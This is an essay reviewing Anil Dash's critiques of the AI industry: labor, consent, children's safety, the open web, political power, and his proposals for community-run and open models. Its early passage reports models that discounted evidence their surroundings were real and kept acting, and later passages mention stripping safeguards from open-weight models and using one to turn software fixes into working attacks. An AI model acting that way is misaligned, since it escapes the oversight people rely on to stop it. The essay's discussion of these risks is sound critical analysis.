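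The computer scientist Cal Newport openly makes a similar argument. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he says the labs are racing haphazardly toward an imagined utopia and that their commitment to superintelligence seems to make them incapable of reform. He dismisses superintelligence completely but still wants outsiders to restrain the companies chasing it, though not to end AI research.

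The reply explains the faulty setup better than it explains what the models did next. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment, so these were not schemes against the company. But the models' behavior was part of the problem, and fixing the internet connection wouldn't have changed it.

The doomers' argument doesn't require today's models to be superintelligent. They argue that developers can't reliably control what a model pursues, and that this will become deadly when models are much stronger. A careless company increases that danger, so Dash's explanation and theirs can both be true. The two explanations differ on what would happen at a careful company. Better tests and real legal accountability should make such incidents rare if carelessness is the whole cause, but if the doomers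 are right, even careful companies will keep having them, with models that are harder to stop each time.

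## The harms he says are neglected, and what he would build instead

Dash often gives the same few reasons to hate AI products. In *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…*, Dash (2025) accused the Big AI companies of undermining labor, taking content without consent, damaging the environment and eroding trust in public discourse. In 2026 he wrote at length about chatbots that harm children, the decline of the open web and the political power of the industry's owners. None of these criticisms depends on his being right about superintelligence.

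### Consent, energy and jobs

His clearest example of work taken without consent is Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Many of its users published their pictures under Creative Commons licenses, which let strangers reuse a work on terms its maker chooses. In an April post about NASA's photographs, Dash (2026) wrote that AI companies had "ransacked" the permissively licensed pictures without asking or paying the photographers. He concedes that this might be legal under most readings of the licenses, but even so, he thinks companies that rich should at least have talked to the people whose work they used.

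Dash's environmental charge is much less developed. He called the impact "egregious" in November 2025, and in September 2026 he listed unwanted data centers among the things that make the public angry, but neither post gives figures for electricity, water or emissions. He had also credited recent models with "vast improvements in efficiency" in *What Would “Good” AI Look Like?* (Dash, 2025).

In *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released*, Dash (2026) insists that executives had wanted to cut these workers all along and used AI as an excuse, and that bots had not replaced them. He points to the recruiters who used to look for candidates from underrepresented groups, whose bosses stopped wanting that work done rather than handing it to ChatGPT. He also rejects the theory that companies had hired too many people when interest rates were low, arguing that a large organization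 needs spare staff to start anything new. That is true, but it leaves open how many spare staff these companies needed.

Amazon, for example, confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts in late January 2026. *The people we left behind* (The Next Web, 2026) complained that AI was getting most of the credit for losses like these. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether Dash is right about any particular company, since a company can claim to have replaced workers with software whether or not it has. Dash also complicates his own account by writing that companies invested in coding tools partly to avoid ever paying coders so well again. If the tools work, AI will lower pay as well as provide an excuse for layoffs.

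### Chatbots and children

In February 2026, Dash wrote in *How did we end up threatening our kids’ lives with AI?* (Dash, 2026) that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged children to end their lives, and that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualized images of children for paying subscribers. He added in a follow-up, *Taking action against AI harms* (Dash, 2026), that several of the children harmed by chatbots had first used them for homework help.

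Other reporting supports part of this. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, the Washington Post found that xAI had embraced sexualized material to gain relevance and ignored internal warnings about the risks. Dash also tells parents that not even other LLMs encourage self-harm as ChatGPT does, but he offers no comparison of the products to support that claim.

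Dash's explanation is that companies can harm children without anyone intending to. Tech companies often tie employees' pay to how many people use a feature, and a distressed teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours raises that number just as a satisfied customer does. Dash says companies also got rid of many of the safety staff who might have objected. Doomers fear that an AI system will pursue a measurable target at the expense of what people actually wanted, and Dash finds a similar fault in the companies.

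Dash tells people who call such failures inevitable that if these products couldn't exist without harming children, "that’s a reason not to ship them at all". This brings him even closer to the doomers, because Yudkowsky and Soares reason the same way about superintelligence. He can consistently reject their prediction, since he is talking about harm that has already happened, but he can't reasonably object to the ban they propose just because it is drastic.

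### The open web and its owners

Search engines used to copy websites and send them readers in return. In *Endgame for the Open Web*, Dash (2026) argues that AI companies have broken this bargain by copying the same pages but answering readers' questions themselves. A site therefore pays to serve their crawlers, the programs that collect its pages, and then loses the visitor. He says traffic to technology publishers has fallen by more than 50 percent, and by more than 90 percent at some.

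For decades, websites used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers how to behave. Compliance was voluntary, and Dash says the Big AI companies decided to ignore the file. Publishers have responded with passwords, paywalls and blocks, which also shut out researchers and the Internet Archive. Coding agents, which Dash otherwise welcomes, send the volunteers who maintain open source software so many bad contributions that dozens of popular projects have restricted or stopped submissions from newcomers.

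Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, agrees there is evidence for everything on this list. But Downes (2026) finds Dash vague about who the attackers are, and says many of the abusive crawlers don't belong to the billionaires. If so, defeating Big AI would leave much of the problem in place, and free models might make it worse by letting more people run crawlers and agents.

Dash worries about political control because it can block remedies for the other harms. In February he accused David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, of a very broad range of conflicts of interest through his AI investments, and said the administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI. In September, Dash wrote that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had nearly doubled their political spending from $63 million in 2024. He also cited former partner John O'Farrell, who had publicly accused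 the firm of "political infiltration" of AI policy.

Dash also wrote in February that Trump's allies had captured the Federal Trade Commission, so it wouldn't be able to protect citizens from these companies. That may be too sweeping. In September 2025 the commission had ordered several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that children use as companions, though it ordered them only to provide information. Dash expected states and foreign governments to push back, but too slowly to protect children in the meantime.

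### Whether people neglect these harms

Dash wrote in February that "very few have even noticed" what chatbots were doing to children. He blames this kind of neglect mainly on hype, propaganda from AI's advocates and captured regulators. Some critics of AI instead blame doomers, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Dash came closest to that argument in October 2026, when he accused tech tycoons of "boasting about how they’re going to cause the end of the world". He treats such talk as bragging, but doesn't say that it distracts people from anything.

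Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely it was, or how serious it would be.

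Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered those harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. A few frightening headlines therefore probably don't distract people much, though the experiments didn't measure the effect of years of coverage.

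They also measured public concern, not where money or lawmakers' time goes. A participant can give both kinds of risk a high score, but a legislative committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them, as does a foundation with one grant left to award. Talk of extinction could therefore take resources away from present harms even if the public stayed just as worried about them.

These results strongly suggest that the public cares about present harms, but people who care don't always act. Dash complained in February that most of the people in tech he had talked to who knew what chatbots were doing to children hadn't taken "a single action about it". He advised parents who want to keep ChatGPT out of a school to talk about child safety, because people tend to dismiss arguments about the environment, labor and intellectual property.

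He may be too pessimistic about labor. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about near-term harms raised concern about AI. These harms included mental health problems, as Dash would expect, but also lost jobs.

### What he means by good AI

Dash thinks critics should describe the AI they would accept, and in May 2025 Dash offered six criteria:

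- **Consent:** creators agree to the use of their work and share in any revenue if the terms say so.
- **Accuracy:** the system doesn't make things up, or it clearly labels answers that may be false. Dash allows that this may require something other than an LLM.
- **Energy:** its makers are open about how much energy it uses, and encourage people to use something simpler, such as ordinary search, where that will do.
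- **Openness:** it is fully open source. Dash says that "open weights" are not enough, since a company can release a model's parameters while keeping its training data secret.
- **Control:** a cooperative, university, nonprofit or similar community runs it.
- **Access:** people can use it on different devices, in different countries and with different abilities, and it lasts longer than the investors' money.

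He says the list isn't comprehensive, and it leaves out two important subjects, jobs and dangerous abilities. A model built with everyone's consent could still put an illustrator out of work, and a system very good at breaking into computers could meet all six criteria.

A year later he had found an example. In *(One) Good AI Is Here*, Dash (2026) praised CorridorKey, a free tool that helps filmmakers separate actors from a green-screen background. Niko Pueringer, a cofounder of the video studio Corridor Digital, avoided the consent problem by training the tool's neural network on footage he had generated by computer. Volunteers soon adapted the tool to run on ordinary desktop computers, and Pueringer said he would release all the training data.

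Dash concludes that if a small team can do this, the biggest companies have no excuse. The comparison isn't fair, because a computer can generate endless green-screen footage, whereas a general chatbot needs enormous amounts of other people's writing. Dash had asked whether LLMs inevitably cause these harms, and we can't tell from CorridorKey because it isn't an LLM. Pueringer also used a popular commercial AI tool to help build his training software, so even this example relied partly on Big AI. CorridorKey's license also restricts commercial use, which the standard definition of open source does not allow. Dash calls this "a distinction without a difference", since anyone could rebuild the tool from what Pueringer has shared.

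CorridorKey is still good evidence for the smaller claim that people outside the industry can make useful, specialized AI that mostly meets his criteria.

### The platform war

Small tools won't defeat ChatGPT by themselves, so in June 2026 Dash proposed four tactics in *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*. First, people should reach AI through open interfaces that the big companies don't control. Second, those interfaces should let people switch providers easily. Third, free models should do as much of the work as they can. Fourth, developers should listen to people who are angry about AI and build tools that respect their objections.

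The first three tactics work together. Suppose an office uses an open chat program that can send each request to any of several models. It could use a free model to summarize meetings and pay for a commercial one only when a programming task is too hard for the free one. The staff wouldn't have to learn anything new, and the office could drop a company that raised its prices. Dash rates progress on interfaces and switching as "good", and on free models as "okay" because they are still too clunky for most people. He expects the fourth tactic to be tough, and admits this is where most people think he is crazy.

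The third tactic relies on his rule that free models trail the best commercial ones by about six months. Measurements from 2026 mostly suggest a shorter lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its index of general ability, where the gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the best open-weight model it tracks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind.

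How far open models lag behind depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the delay peaking at almost ten months around the end of 2024 and later falling to about two. Six months is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it somewhat overstates the delay for the best open models of 2026.

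Free models may not beat Big AI even if they trail it by only a short time. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and many people will pay for those. So the big companies can keep charging for their newest models even if free ones make last year's abilities almost worthless commercially.

The plan also conflicts with the standard for good AI that he set in 2025. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 would weaken Big AI, but the companies that make them don't release the training data, so outsiders can't check whether anyone consented to its use.

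### His dispute with people who reject AI

Many of Dash's readers want people to stop using AI altogether. He argued against this view in November 2025, after the writer Rodrigo Ghedin published *I think nobody wants AI in Firefox, Mozilla*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was considering a panel for AI features, and Ghedin correctly reported that comments on its forum were overwhelmingly negative. Dash replied that hundreds of millions of people were choosing to use AI tools anyway, often in ways that put their privacy at risk. He wanted Mozilla to add a switch that turns off every AI feature and to market Firefox as the best AI browser for people who hate Big AI.

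His model was Firefox's success twenty years earlier. Millions of people were using Internet Explorer, an insecure browser that filled their screens with pop-up ads. Firefox's supporters offered them a safer browser that also had tabs, rather than telling them they deserved the trouble.

In August 2026, Dash argued that shaming users can't work. Many people are embarrassed to be on Facebook but still use it, and the company makes just as much money from them. He says investors have already accounted for the shame in their business plans, so scolding mostly makes people quieter about what they use. He accuses critics who scold anyway of laziness and arrogance.

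His examples are less one-sided than he suggests. He says the #DeleteUber campaign was briefly very effective and that Uber quickly adapted to the criticisms, which sounds like at least a partial success. He also says stigma has worked well among artists. In February he advised getting employers off X and keeping ChatGPT out of schools, so he does think refusal can work when it comes from an institution.

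People who reject AI can reply that a friendlier version would normalize a harmful product. A browser sold as the ethical way to use AI might reassure people who would otherwise have given AI up, as "light" cigarettes reassured smokers. Ben Green argues that critics should undermine the industry's legitimacy, which supports this reply because it is hard to do that while promoting a nicer version of the industry's product. Dash reports that his critics make a blunter objection, that there couldn't be a good AI at all.

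Who is right depends on which harm the critic has in mind. A community-run tool could fix harms that come from how companies behave, such as spying on users or taking work without permission, but it couldn't satisfy someone who thinks generated pictures are bad for artists no matter who owns the generator. Firefox had an easier task, because hardly anyone who hated pop-ups wanted people to stop using the web.

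### Models that nobody can recall

People worried about existential risk have a different objection to his plan. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict who uses it or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't get the copies back, and anyone with the skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

Dash saw the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's newest product as a reason to look for alternatives, because he thought it showed that users of Big AI are at the mercy of "corrupt billionaires bickering with one another". But someone worried about existential risk could say that the suspension worked only because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If the model had been a free download, officials could not have suspended it, even if the danger had been real.

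The objection doesn't depend on superintelligence. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and the model turned some of those fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Dash hasn't answered this objection. He comes closest in his post on CorridorKey, where he says AI should solve "a specific problem for a particular community" instead of trying to be everything to everyone. That narrow focus is a safeguard for CorridorKey, since a stranger who copies it can only cut actors out of green backgrounds. The same safeguard isn't available for the general-purpose free models in his platform plan, which are useful against Big AI because they can do many things.

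He also says that anybody can examine a completely open model and know exactly how it works. Openness does let outsiders study a model without its owner's permission. But a large model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers who can read all of them still can't reliably predict what it will do. Dash made much the same complaint about LLMs in 2023.
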